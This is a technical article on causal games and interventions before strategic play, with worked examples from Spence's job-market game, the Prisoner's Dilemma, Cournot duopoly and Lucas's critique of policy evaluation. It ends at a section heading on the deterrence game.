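# Interventions before strategic play in multi-agent causal models and their effect on equilibria

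## Games drawn as causal graphs

A causal game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, each with its own goals, whose choices and circumstances affect one another through known causal relationships. It combines causal models, which predict what happens when someone outside a system changes part of it, with game theory, which predicts what people, firms or computer programs will do when the best choice for each depends on the choices of the others. An intervention before strategic play is a change to the game that the players learn about in time to rethink their behaviour. For example, if a government announced that a lottery would fill university places, employers would revise how much weight they give to a degree. The same change can have quite different effects if employers don't know about it.

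*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gave the subject its present form. Its main example, a game between a job-seeker and a firm, is small enough to solve by hand, as is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Causal graphs and the do-operation

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into B are B's parents, and B comes with a table that lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

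P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A graph with such tables is a Bayesian network, and it can describe data well even if its arrows represent only statistical dependence. Reading the arrows causally adds the claim that if someone outside the system changes one variable, the tables of all the other variables stay the same.

A hard intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x), deletes every arrow into X, sets X to x, and keeps the rest of the graph and its tables. The factor for X then drops out of the product above. A soft intervention replaces X's table with a different one, possibly giving X different parents, without fixing X to a single value.

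Observing that X = x is another matter, because the arrows into X remain in place and the value of X is then evidence about whatever caused it. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, illustrate the difference with military deterrence. A state's strength affects whether it sends its adversary an explicit warning or a vague one, and strength also affects whether the adversary attacks. To find the chance of an attack after do(explicit warning), take the chance of an attack for a strong state and for a weak one, given an explicit warning, and average the two using the proportions of strong and weak states in general:

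P(attack | do(explicit)) = Σ P(attack | explicit, strength) × P(strength)

For a warning that one merely observes, the weights are P(strength | explicit) instead.

Suppose that the state is strong half the time and sends an explicit warning only when it is strong. The adversary attacks exactly when the state is weak, whatever the message. The state gets 1 if there is no attack and −1 if the adversary attacks it while it is weak. An explicit warning implies that the state is strong, so the expected payoff given a warning is 1. Now suppose the state's allies force it to always send an explicit warning. Its expected payoff is then 0, because it is still weak half the time and the warning does not affect whether the adversary attacks.

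### Agents, decisions and payoffs

A causal game divides its variables into chance, decision and utility variables. A chance variable, such as a worker's temperament, has a probability table like any variable in a Bayesian network. A decision variable belongs to one agent and starts without a table, which the agent then supplies. The arrows into a decision variable show which other variables the agent observes before it chooses. Utility variables hold the payoffs, and an agent with several receives their sum. All the agents know the graph and the probability tables of the chance variables.

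A decision rule gives the probability of each action available at a decision, given what the agent observes. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules, and a policy profile is the collection of all the agents' policies. The distinction between a rule and a policy matters when an agent makes more than one decision. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) gives an example in which a homeowner may build a patio and considers poisoning the neighbour's tree, which blocks the ocean view. The neighbour can see whether the tree looks sick but not whether she poisoned it, and he may call a tree doctor. She then sees whether the doctor came and decides whether to build. Her policy has two decision rules, one for poisoning the tree and one for building the patio, while his has one, for calling the doctor.

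Once every agent has a policy, all the tables are full and the game is an ordinary Bayesian network. Write π for the policy profile. The probability of any outcome is the product of the chance and utility tables and the decision rules in π, and agent i's expected utility is the average of its total payoff under those probabilities:

EUᵢ(π) = Σ P^π(outcome) × (i's total payoff in that outcome)

A policy πᵢ is a best response to the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ if EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every alternative policy πᵢ′. A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which every agent plays a best response, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. At least one exists whenever each agent remembers, at every decision, what it observed and did earlier. Hammond and colleagues also give a weaker sufficient condition.

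A game is causal if its arrows are drawn so that, whatever policies the agents choose, the resulting network correctly predicts the effect of do(X = x) for any variable X.

### Where the model comes from

Influence diagrams are the single-agent ancestor. Miller and co-workers in 1976, and Howard and Matheson in 1984, drew one person's decision problem as a graph with chance, decision and utility variables. Koller and Milch (2003) extended the drawing to several agents in the journal version of their paper, and their purpose was computational. The usual way to write down a game with several moves is a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event, and such trees quickly become enormous. Koller and Milch imagine landowners along a new road, each of whom decides what to build after seeing only the plots immediately to the north. With n landowners the diagram grows in proportion to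 n and the tree grows exponentially. (The advantage can also run the other way: a very lopsided game tree may be smaller than a naively drawn diagram of the same game.)

Accounts differ on how causal those diagrams already were. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of game theory and Pearl's theory of causation, which seems generous. Pearl sorts causal models into three levels by the questions they can answer: what we can learn about one variable from another, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened had something been different. Hammond and colleagues place multi-agent influence diagrams between the first and second levels. An agent's decision works like an intervention, but the arrows between the other variables need not be causal, so the diagram may not correctly predict what happens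 when an outsider changes one of those variables.

Heckerman and Shachter had already combined causal modelling with decision analysis for a single agent. In 2002, Philip Dawid gave each variable in an influence diagram an extra parent that stands for its probability table, so that changing a table becomes an operation on the graph. He did not examine how one table might depend on another. Such dependence is hard to avoid in a game, because agents choose their decision rules in light of the payoffs and each other's rules. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, studied equilibria in Koller and Milch's diagrams but did not treat causality. The 2023 paper made the arrows in these diagrams causal and added arrows between the extra parents, which it calls mechanism variables.

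### The job-market game

The economist Michael Spence introduced the original version of this game in 1973, in his work on education as a signal to employers. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy and knows which, decides whether to go to university. The firm sees whether the worker went, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job.

A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard-working worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gets 3 if it hires a hard worker, −2 if it hires a lazy one, −1 if it rejects a hard worker and 0 if it rejects a lazy one. The graph has an arrow from temperament to the worker's decision and another from the worker's decision to the firm's, but none from temperament to the firm's decision. The worker's utility depends on temperament and both decisions, while the firm's utility depends on temperament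 and its own decision.

The firm's best choice depends on r, the probability that the applicant is hard-working given what the firm has seen. Hiring yields 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2 on average, and rejecting yields −r. Hiring is at least as good when 5r − 2 ≥ −r, which means r ≥ 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the firm is indifferent and may hire with any probability.

Let a be the probability that the firm hires someone who went to university, and b the probability that it hires someone who did not. A hard-working worker gains from university if 5a − 1 > 5b, that is, if a − b > 1/5. A lazy worker gains if a − b > 2/5. The equilibria therefore depend on the gap a − b. Suppose, as Hammond and colleagues do, that half of all workers are hard-working.

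If the gap is below 1/5, nobody goes to university. The absence of a degree then carries no information, so r stays at 1/2 and the firm hires everyone without a degree, which makes b = 1. Since a cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 0, so any value of a keeps it below 1/5.

If the gap is exactly 1/5, lazy workers don't go to university and hard workers are indifferent. Some hard workers must go, because otherwise b would be 1 and a would have to be 6/5. Everyone with a degree is then hard-working, so a = 1 and b = 4/5. The firm randomises over applicants without a degree only if it is indifferent about hiring them, which requires exactly a third of them to be hard-working. If a share x of hard workers goes to university, then (1 − x)/(2 − x) = 1/3, so x = 1/2.

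A gap strictly between 1/5 and 2/5 is impossible. Only hard workers would study, so the firm would hire every graduate and reject everyone else, making the gap 1. A lazy worker would then study too, because the job is worth 5 and a degree lowers their payoff by only 2, so education cannot cleanly separate the two types with these payoffs.

In the remaining case, the gap is 2/5 or more. All hard workers study, so at least half of graduates are hard-working and a = 1. If any lazy workers did not study, the firm would recognise them and set b = 0, so they would prefer to study. Everyone therefore studies, and b can be anything from 0 to 3/5.

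| | Hard-working worker | Lazy worker | Firm, after university | Firm, after no university | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | Stays away | Stays away | Hires with any probability | Always hires | 5 |
| Some hard workers study | Goes with probability 1/2 | Stays away | Always hires | Hires with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody studies | Goes | Goes | Always hires | Hires with probability 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

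The last figure is the average of 4 for a hard worker and 3 for a lazy one. The firm earns 1/2 on average in all three families, so only the worker's average payoff depends on which family occurs. In the middle family, the worker gets a job with probability 17/20. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives 9/10, which is correct only for hard workers.

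When a game has several equilibria, a question about it can have several answers, which also depend on whether one observes or intervenes. Observing that the worker went to university rules out the first family of equilibria. In the second family, the worker must then be hard-working and has an expected payoff of 4; in the third, the expected payoff is 7/2. If instead someone forces the worker to go, and the firm keeps the decision rule it already had, the worker is as likely to be lazy as hard-working. The average cost of university is then 3/2, and the expected payoff is 5a − 3/2. This equals 7/2 in the second and third families, where a = 1. In the first family, a can take any value from 0 to 1, so the expected payoff can lie anywhere from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues list only these two end points, which are the answers if the firm never randomises after seeing a degree.

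### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate with the other by keeping silent or to defect by informing. Neither knows the other's choice. The payoffs, in the version that Mishra and colleagues use, are years in jail with a minus sign, Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | (−1, −1) | (−5, 0) |
| Alice defects | (0, −5) | (−2, −2) |

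The graph of the prisoner's dilemma has two decision variables with no arrow between them, and each has an arrow to both prisoners' utilities. The missing arrow means only that neither prisoner knows the other's choice when deciding, so they need not act at the same moment.

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets −2 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better for her whatever Bob does. If he cooperates with probability c, her expected gain from defecting instead of cooperating is c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c, which is at least 1. The payoffs are symmetric, so defection also dominates for Bob, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives them four years in jail in total, compared with two if both cooperated.

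## Intervening before and after policies are chosen

In an ordinary causal graph, intervening on one variable leaves the conditional probability tables of the others unchanged. In a game, the agents' decision rules stay unchanged only if the agents don't learn of the intervention in time to respond. The two cases need different calculations. Hammond and colleagues do both on one graph by adding the decision rules to it as variables.

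### Building the mechanised graph

Mechanising the graph of the job-market game gives each of its five variables (temperament, two decisions and two utilities) an extra parent, called its mechanism variable, whose value is the entire table that governs it. The mechanism variable is written Π for a decision, where its value is a decision rule, and Θ for any other variable, where its value is a probability table. For example, the value of Θ for temperament is "hard-working with probability 1/2", and one possible value of Π for the firm is "hire every graduate, and hire other applicants with probability 4/5".

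Next, draw arrows from mechanism variables into the two decision rules, because agents choose their rules in light of the rest of the game:

- The worker's rule depends on the firm's rule, the worker's payoffs and the share of hard workers.
- The firm's rule depends on the worker's rule, the firm's payoffs and the share of hard workers.

No arrow leads from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows how the firm hires does not need to know why. For the same reason, none leads from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule.

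It may seem odd that the worker's rule depends on the share of hard workers, given that workers know their own temperament. The reason is that a best response maximises the average payoff over both temperaments. If there were no lazy workers, any plan for what a lazy worker would do would count as a best response, so the set of best responses does change with the share. The arrow disappears if one also requires sensible plans for situations that never arise. (A graphical test, explained in the next section but one, finds all such arrows without using the payoffs.)

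Each decision rule now depends on the other, which creates a loop in the graph. Ordinary causal graphs forbid such loops and usually assume that each mechanism is independent of the others, an assumption that fails in games. The two rules have to be found together, as a mutually consistent pair, rather than one after the other.

In Hammond and colleagues' definition, the extra arrows come only from other mechanism variables. A decision rule covers every possible observation, so it cannot depend on which one the agent makes. *Causality and Game Theory* (Smithline, 2025), a short introduction to the subject, instead describes the arrows as running from what an agent observes to its decision rule.

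The last component is a rationality relation for each decision. For every combination of values of the rule's parents, it lists the decision rules that the agent might adopt, and there must always be at least one. The usual relation is best response. The list can contain several rules because of ties. For example, if exactly a third of the applicants without a degree are hard-working, the firm may hire them with any probability.

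A policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation is a rational outcome. In the job-market game, under best response, the rational outcomes are the three families of Nash equilibria found earlier. When each agent makes one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are exactly the Nash equilibria. When an agent makes more than one, a profile can satisfy the relation for each decision rule separately without being an equilibrium. For example, Koller and Milch's homeowner might have a policy of not poisoning the tree and not building the patio if the tree dies. She might gain by changing both rules, even though changing only one gains her nothing.

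Other rationality relations can describe agents that accept any rule whose expected payoff is close enough to the best one, or agents that act at random.

### What an intervention query asks

An interventional query asks how likely an event x is after an intervention I. Hammond and colleagues define the answer as a set:

answer = { P^π(x after I) : π is a rational outcome of the game after I }

The same definition works for expected payoffs, with an average in place of the probability.

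A post-policy intervention acts on a variable of the game itself, such as the worker's decision. It does not change the mechanism variables, so the rational outcomes are those of the original game. One computes its effect by first solving the game and then making the change in each solution.

A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable before the game is solved, and the change can reach the decision rules along the new arrows. An intervention on Θ sets a new probability table. An intervention on Π replaces a decision's rationality relation. In the simplest case, the new relation permits only one rule, whether or not that rule suits the agent. Every other decision keeps its rationality relation, so the other agents can respond.

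An agent's actions can change even when its policy is fixed. If someone secretly sends a worker to university, the firm still sees a degree and applies its existing rule for graduates.

The answer is a set because the game may have several rational outcomes and nothing in its description picks one. Smithline calls this annoying but honest. An analyst who wants a single number can add a rule for selecting an equilibrium, though the number then depends on that rule as well as on the game. (A later section compares ways of summarising the set.)

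The terms vary somewhat. Mishra and colleagues describe a pre-policy intervention as visible to all agents and a post-policy one as visible to none, and they extend the theory to interventions that only some agents see. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "pre-strategy intervention" for steering one chosen agent to bring about a preferred equilibrium.

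### Compulsory university and a lottery

Suppose that someone sends every worker to university without the firm knowing. This is the post-policy case worked out earlier. The worker's expected payoff is 5a − 3/2, where a is the probability that the firm hires a graduate, and it can take any value from −3/2 to 7/2.

Values below 7/2 arise only if nobody studied before the intervention, because the firm then never expected to meet a graduate and its plan for one could not lower its expected payoff. A plan to hire only some graduates can still be reasonable, because a firm that thought an unexpected graduate had a one-in-three chance of being hard-working would be indifferent between hiring and rejecting them.

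The firm can also end up worse off. It now hires hard-working and lazy workers with the same probability a, so its average payoff is a − 1/2, compared with 1/2 in every equilibrium of the original game.

Now suppose the order is public. The intervention fixes the worker's decision rule at "always go", and the firm responds. The firm knows that half of all graduates are hard-working, which is above its threshold of 1/3, so it hires them all. The worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. The firm's rule for applicants without a degree can be anything, because there are no such applicants. There are therefore infinitely many rational outcomes, and the worker gets 7/2 in all of them.

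A public lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2 does better. Half of the graduates are hard-working and so are half of the others, so a degree no longer tells the firm anything, and it hires everyone. Workers pay the average cost of 3/2 only half the time:

5 − (1/2)(3/2) = 17/4

Hammond and colleagues compare these two interventions, a secret order and a public lottery, but they differ in two respects. If the lottery were secret too, they would differ in only one, and the worker's expected payoff under the lottery would be 5(a + b)/2 − 3/4, where b is again the probability that the firm hires someone without a degree. If nobody studied before, b is 1 and a can be anything from 0 to 1, so the payoff can take any value from 7/4 to 17/4. The family in which some hard workers study gives 15/4, and the family in which everybody studies gives 7/4 to 13/4, both within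 that interval.

| Worker's expected payoff | The firm does not know | The firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A fair lottery decides | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

Keeping an intervention secret can reverse the sign of its effect. In the equilibrium where everybody studies and the firm rejects anyone without a degree, a worker expects a payoff of 7/2. A secret lottery lowers this to 7/4, because half of the workers now lack a degree that the firm still demands. If the firm finds out and revises its rule, the payoff rises to 17/4, which is more than the original 7/2. Smithline draws the same distinction in general terms, between the post-policy answer, which isolates the direct effect, and the pre-policy answer, which also includes the adjustment of the equilibrium.

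In both versions of the lottery, the same table governs the worker's decision. Earlier work, including Dawid's, treated replacing a variable's table and fixing its mechanism variable as the same operation. Hammond and colleagues regard the two as essentially equivalent when there is a single agent with a good enough memory. This equivalence is reasonable for the agent's own decisions but not for chance variables. Even with no other agent involved, a walker who learns that the chance of rain has risen from 1/10 to 9/10 will take an umbrella, while one who has not heard may leave it at home.

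### Observing a rule and imposing it

*Observing* that the worker uses a certain decision rule leaves all the arrows in place. It only rules out the equilibria in which the worker does not use that rule.

No equilibrium contains the lottery rule. Both temperaments would have to be willing to randomise, which requires a − b to be 1/5 for the hard workers and 2/5 for the lazy ones, and it cannot equal both. The question therefore has no answer, whereas imposing the same rule gives 17/4.

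Observing a rule and imposing it can differ even when the rule belongs to an equilibrium. In one family, half of the hard workers study and none of the lazy ones do. If we observe this rule, we can infer that b is 4/5 and that the worker's expected payoff is 4. If someone publicly imposes the rule instead, the firm hires every graduate and remains indifferent about the other applicants, a third of whom are hard-working, so b can be anything from 0 to 1. In the equilibrium, b had to be 4/5 to keep the hard workers indifferent, but workers who follow an imposed rule don't need to be indifferent. Their expected payoff is 1 + 15b/4, which ranges from 1 to 19/4.

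### Is it only a different game?

One could object that a pre-policy intervention is just a different game. Hammond and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they describe its result as a "slightly different game" that the agents knowingly play. The calculation also supports this objection, because one can get 17/4 without any mechanism variables by replacing the worker's decision with a coin toss and solving what remains. Economists have long compared equilibria in this way.

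However, someone still has to decide which new game to solve. The lottery calculation replaced one decision rule and assumed that both agents' payoffs and the share of hard workers would stay the same, and that the firm would still best respond. These are causal assumptions, and they could be false. If a lottery filled the lecture halls with reluctant students and made a degree more unpleasant for everyone, the costs of 1 and 2 would no longer hold, and 17/4 would be the solution to a game that didn't match the situation. The mechanised graph makes these assumptions explicit by showing which mechanisms the intervention replaces, which may respond and which stay the same.

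*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) builds a theory on the sceptic's view. It treats every intervention as an edit to the game, which is then solved again. The edit can fix a variable, change a payoff, change the set of players, or change the rule that selects among equilibria. The analyst has to state the selection rule explicitly because it is part of the model. None of these edits holds the other players' behaviour fixed, so none directly represents a secret order to go to university.

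### Information and timing

Hammond and colleagues distinguish "pre-policy" from "post-policy" interventions by what agents know when they make their decisions, not by the order of play. The terms suggest a difference in timing, and Mishra and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that earlier work placed "chronological constraints" on interventions.

Suppose a university secretly starts admitting students by lottery, and two years later a firm designs its hiring system without knowing about the change. The lottery is a post-policy intervention for that firm, even though it came first. If a government instead announces a lottery that will begin in three years, a firm designing its hiring system today can take it into account. That lottery is a pre-policy intervention for the firm, even though it has not yet begun.

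Timing still matters in that the agent must get the information while it can change its rule. A firm that learns of the lottery after permanently locking its hiring software is no better off than one that never learns of it.

A secret intervention must also be unsuspected. If the firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a secret lottery, it will account for that chance when choosing its rule, so the game should include the lottery as a chance variable.

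### What the calculations assume

All the agents must know the values of the parameter variables, including any that an intervention has changed. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a common prior, meaning that the agents start with the same beliefs about the chances in the game. They leave aside the more complicated case in which those beliefs differ. In the public lottery, only the firm has to respond, so only the firm needs to know about the change. If an intervention makes several agents revise their rules, each must also expect the others to revise theirs.

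The answers also depend on the rationality relation. Suppose the firm accepts any rule that gives it an expected payoff within ε of the maximum. After the public lottery, its expected payoff is (a + b)/2 − 1/2, which is at most 1/2, so it accepts any rule for which (a + b)/2 is at least 1 − ε. The worker's expected payoff can then be anything from 17/4 − 5ε to 17/4, instead of exactly 17/4. With ε = 1/10, that range is 3.75 to 4.25. It is five times as wide as the firm's tolerance because the worker has more at stake in each hiring decision.

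Finally, the definition compares rational outcomes before and after a change but does not describe how agents move from one to the other. A firm might have to learn its new best response from years of disappointing recruits.

### Lucas's critique of policy evaluation

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected to the way his profession forecast the effects of government policy. The standard models had the form

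yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains policy variables such as tax rates, ε is random, and θ is a list of fixed numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists put new values of x into the equation and kept θ the same. But θ reflects how households and firms make decisions, and these depend on what they expect the government to do. Lucas proposed that policy should follow a rule with parameters λ, and that θ should be a function of them, θ(λ).

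In a causal game, λ corresponds to the mechanism variable for policy, and θ (despite the letter) corresponds to the decision rules Π. An arrow from the first to the second represents the dependence of θ on λ. The standard method treated interventions as post-policy, although the question was usually about pre-policy ones.

One of Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose that a household spends a fraction k of its permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much as the income it expects. It can't tell lasting changes in its pay from passing ones, so it estimates its permanent income from a weighted average of past pay, in which each year counts w times as much as the year after it. Now the government promises a permanent supplement s. The household raises its spending by ks at once. An equation estimated from its past behaviour predicts, n years after the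 supplement begins, an increase of only

ks × [(1 − β) + β(1 − w)(1 + w + … + wⁿ)]

where β is the factor by which the household discounts next year's income. With β = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the forecast is 55% of the true effect in the first year and about 78% in the second. The error fades in this case, but Lucas shows that for a supplement that grows at a steady rate it never does.

The errors can be large. Earlier estimates of the effect of an investment tax credit assumed that firms would regard it as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that firms know will last for one year on average and then be absent for five. Firms hurry to invest while it lasts, and with plausible values for the cost of capital and depreciation, the effect is about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He expected a more realistic model, in which investment takes time, to give a somewhat smaller ratio.

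Lucas did not trust the standard method for unannounced policies either. People notice such changes gradually, and an outsider cannot predict how their behaviour will shift in the meantime. This limits the use of post-policy answers, which are most believable for a single event or a short period. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* addressed the problem by simulating different rates of money growth in two existing forecasting models while letting expectations respond.

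Lucas's households respond to policy, but agents in a causal game also respond to one another, so a single policy may be compatible with several sets of decision rules. If the share of hard workers in the job-market game falls from a half to a quarter and neither side notices, both keep their old rules, and the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 13/4, depending on which equilibrium they were in.

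If both know, the old equilibria no longer exist. The firm no longer wants to hire an average applicant, who is hard-working with probability 1/4, below its threshold of 1/3. In one kind of equilibrium, nobody studies, the firm hires nobody without a degree, and the worker gets 0. In the other, all the hard workers and two-thirds of the lazy ones study. Exactly a third of graduates are then hard-working, and the firm hires each graduate with probability 2/5, which leaves the lazy workers indifferent about studying. The worker's expected payoff is then 1/4, whereas extrapolating the old decision rules would have predicted at least 13/4.

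The critique also applies to governments, which choose their policies for reasons of their own. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended is open to the same objection. Grossman responds by separating counterfactuals from forecasts and modelling the choice of policy itself. The lottery shows why the separation matters. If someone imposed it, workers could expect 17/4, but no equilibrium of the game gives a reason to forecast that this will happen. To support such a forecast, the game would need another agent, with its own payoffs, who decides whether to hold a lottery.

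## The same interventions in equations and game trees

Economists usually model an announced change by writing each agent's best response as an equation and solving the equations again. Game theorists often draw the game as a tree, change a branch and solve the tree. Both methods are much older than mechanised graphs and are enough for many questions. The equations do fall short in some cases, which a market with two firms can illustrate.

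### Two firms choosing quantities

Two firms sell the same product and choose their quantities, q₁ and q₂, without seeing each other's choice. Production costs nothing, and the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂. (Augustin Cournot published the first model of this kind in 1838.) Firm 1's profit is q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest where its derivative, 120 − 2q₁ − q₂, equals zero. The same holds for firm 2, so the best responses are

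q₁ = 60 − q₂/2

q₂ = 60 − q₁/2

In the only solution, each firm produces 40. Suppose an outsider fixes firm 1's output at 60. Firm 2 produces 30 if it knows this before it chooses, but still produces 40 if it doesn't.

| | q₁ | q₂ | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1600 | 1600 |
| Firm 2 knows | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1800 | 900 |
| Firm 2 does not know | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1200 | 800 |

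Applying do(q₁ = 60) to the two equations replaces the equation for q₁ with q₁ = 60 and leaves the other unchanged. This gives q₂ = 30, the second firm's best response if it knows that q₁ = 60. No intervention on q₁ in this system can give both q₁ = 60 and q₂ = 40.

The trouble is that q₁ stands for two things. Firm 2 never sees firm 1's output, so its equation cannot describe a reaction to that output. It describes how firm 2's plan depends on firm 1's plan. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the plans separates the two:

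r₁ = 60 − r₂/2

r₂ = 60 − r₁/2

q₁ = r₁

q₂ = r₂

Setting do(r₁ = 60) gives r₂ = 30, so q₂ = 30. Setting do(q₁ = 60) leaves both plans at 40, so q₂ = 40. The plans r₁ and r₂ are the decision rules Π of the mechanised graph. Each is a single number here because neither firm observes anything before it chooses and each has only one best response.

If firm 2 could see firm 1's output before choosing its own, its decision rule would be a function of q₁, and q₂ = 60 − q₁/2 would maximize its profit at every q₁. If firm 1 were then secretly ordered to produce 60 units, firm 2 would still produce 30, because it would see firm 1's output. The formula is therefore firm 2's decision rule if firm 2 observes q₁, and otherwise a link between the two firms' decision rules.

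Changes in demand raise the same problem. Suppose the price becomes 150 − q₁ − q₂. If both firms know about the change, each produces 50 and earns 2500. If neither notices, each keeps producing 40, the price is 70 and each earns 2800. Both firms earn more when neither notices because competition would otherwise have led them to increase output.

### Settings and responses

In *Settable Systems*, White and Chalak (2009) try to make Pearl's causal models usable for economists. They object to Pearl's requirement that the equations have exactly one solution for each combination of background conditions. The two-firm market meets this requirement, but the job-market game doesn't, because it has three families of equilibria. Joseph Halpern had already proposed a version without the requirement. White and Chalak reply that Halpern's version lacks the function that gives each variable's value after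 an intervention, so it cannot support the causal claims they want to make.

Their own example has a single decision-maker. A program predicts Y from X by the formula α + βX and picks the weights α and β that minimise the average squared error. It can choose both together, or someone can "clamp" one weight at an arbitrary value and let the program choose the other. The best β for a clamped α is

β = (E[XY] − αE[X]) / E[X²]

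and the best α for a clamped β is E[Y] − βE[X]. Suppose that E[X] = 1, E[Y] = 2, E[X²] = 2 and E[XY] = 3. Choosing both weights together gives α = β = 1. Clamping α at 0 raises the best β to 3/2. But if X never varies, infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy both formulas, since any line through the one relevant point predicts equally well. Pearl's definition then does not apply, even to this very simple program.

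The remedy in a settable system is to split each variable into a setting, which enters the equations of other variables, and a response, which its own equation produces. For the two firms:

response₁ = 60 − setting₂/2

response₂ = 60 − setting₁/2

If the firms' settings are 60 and 40, their responses are 40 and 30. An equilibrium is the special case in which every setting matches its response, so the equations still make sense if there are several equilibria or none. The modeller divides the variables into blocks that respond together, which replaces Pearl's do-operation. If each firm is a block, firm 2 responds to firm 1's setting as above. If both firms form one block, they respond jointly to demand and produce 40 each.

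This split separates what firm 1 must produce from what it would like to produce. A secret order requires separating what firm 1 produces from what firm 2 expects it to produce. In the equations above, setting firm 1's output to 60 always makes firm 2 produce 30. To get a response of 40, the modeller has to add a variable for the expected output, as before.

Hammond and colleagues consider settable systems the closest relative of causal games and see the main difference in the level of detail. A settable system includes the algorithm by which each agent picks its action and, if there are several equilibria, the procedure that selects one. For the job-market game, someone would have to specify how the worker and the firm end up in one of the three families, which is difficult if nobody knows. The added detail is an advantage if the agents are learning programs whose code is available, and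 Hammond and colleagues accept that settable systems may suit such cases better. Settable systems, which White and Chalak introduced, also allow infinitely many agents.

### Loops, and what they leave out

Equations like the two firms' form a loop, and cyclic structural causal models are a general theory of causal models with loops. A solution is a joint probability distribution that satisfies every equation at once, and a model may have many solutions or none. Hammond and colleagues follow this theory in defining an answer as a set, but causal games determine variables by relations rather than functions, because best responses can tie and a function returns only one value.

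A loop also needs an interpretation, because two quantities cannot each be determined before the other. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) discusses two interpretations, one of which treats the equations as update rules, so that each firm responds to what the other did last period. If someone holds firm 1 at 60, firm 2 produces 40 in the first period, before it can react, and 30 from then on. The first period therefore gives the result for a firm that doesn't know about the intervention, and the later periods give the result for a firm that does.

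The paper proposes to treat the equations as describing the state where a continuous process comes to rest. Suppose that firm 2 closes half of the gap to its best response each month. Its output then goes from 40 to 35, 32.5 and 31.25, approaching 30, while firm 1's profit rises from 1200 to 1500, 1650 and 1725, approaching 1800. Judging whether firm 1 can survive the first few months requires this path, which neither the equilibrium equations nor the causal game contains.

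The process may also never settle. With a third firm, each firm's best response is 60 minus half of the others' combined output, and the equilibrium is 30 each. If all three start at 40 and update every period, they alternate between 20 and 40 forever. If firm 1 is instead held at 30, the other two move from 40 to 25, 32.5 and 28.75, and settle at 30. Holding a firm at its equilibrium output doesn't change the solution to the equilibrium equations, but here it makes the process converge.

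Interventions can do the reverse as well. Dash and Druzdzel (2001) proved that a whole class of equilibrium models contains variables whose manipulation makes the system unstable, so that no equilibrium model of it exists any more. The product market can serve as an example. Suppose the firms together always produce 80 units, buyers want D = 120 − p units at price p, and the price falls whenever supply exceeds demand. At rest, D = 80 and p = 40. Written as a causal model of the resting state, this becomes

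D = 80

p = 120 − D

because sales must equal production, and the price must be whatever makes buyers want that amount. Now a government limits buyers to 50 units. Replacing the first equation by D = 50 gives a price of 70. In the actual process, 80 units keep arriving for buyers who may take only 50, and the price keeps falling.

Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, describes such failures with two operators. "Do" manipulates a model, and "Equilibration" turns a model of a process into a model of its resting state. Some models give the same result whichever operator comes first. Dash calls this the EMC property and returns to the subject in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005). The market with rationed buyers lacks the property, but its equilibrium equations still correctly predict that if the firms raise production to 90, the price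 will settle at 30. The equations fail when an intervention disables the feedback that brought the market to rest, and one can't tell from them alone which interventions do that.

Dash's distinction differs from the one between pre-policy and post-policy interventions, although both concern whether one makes a change before or after solving. Dash's Equilibration produces a set of equations, and manipulating them afterwards still lets the other variables respond. A post-policy intervention keeps the solution, which consists of the decision rules the agents had already chosen. In the two-firm market with gradual adjustment, holding q₁ at 60 leads to q₂ = 30 whichever of Dash's operators one applies first. The market therefore passes his test, even though a secret order to hold q₁ at 60 has a different effect from a public one.

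### The deterrence game as a tree

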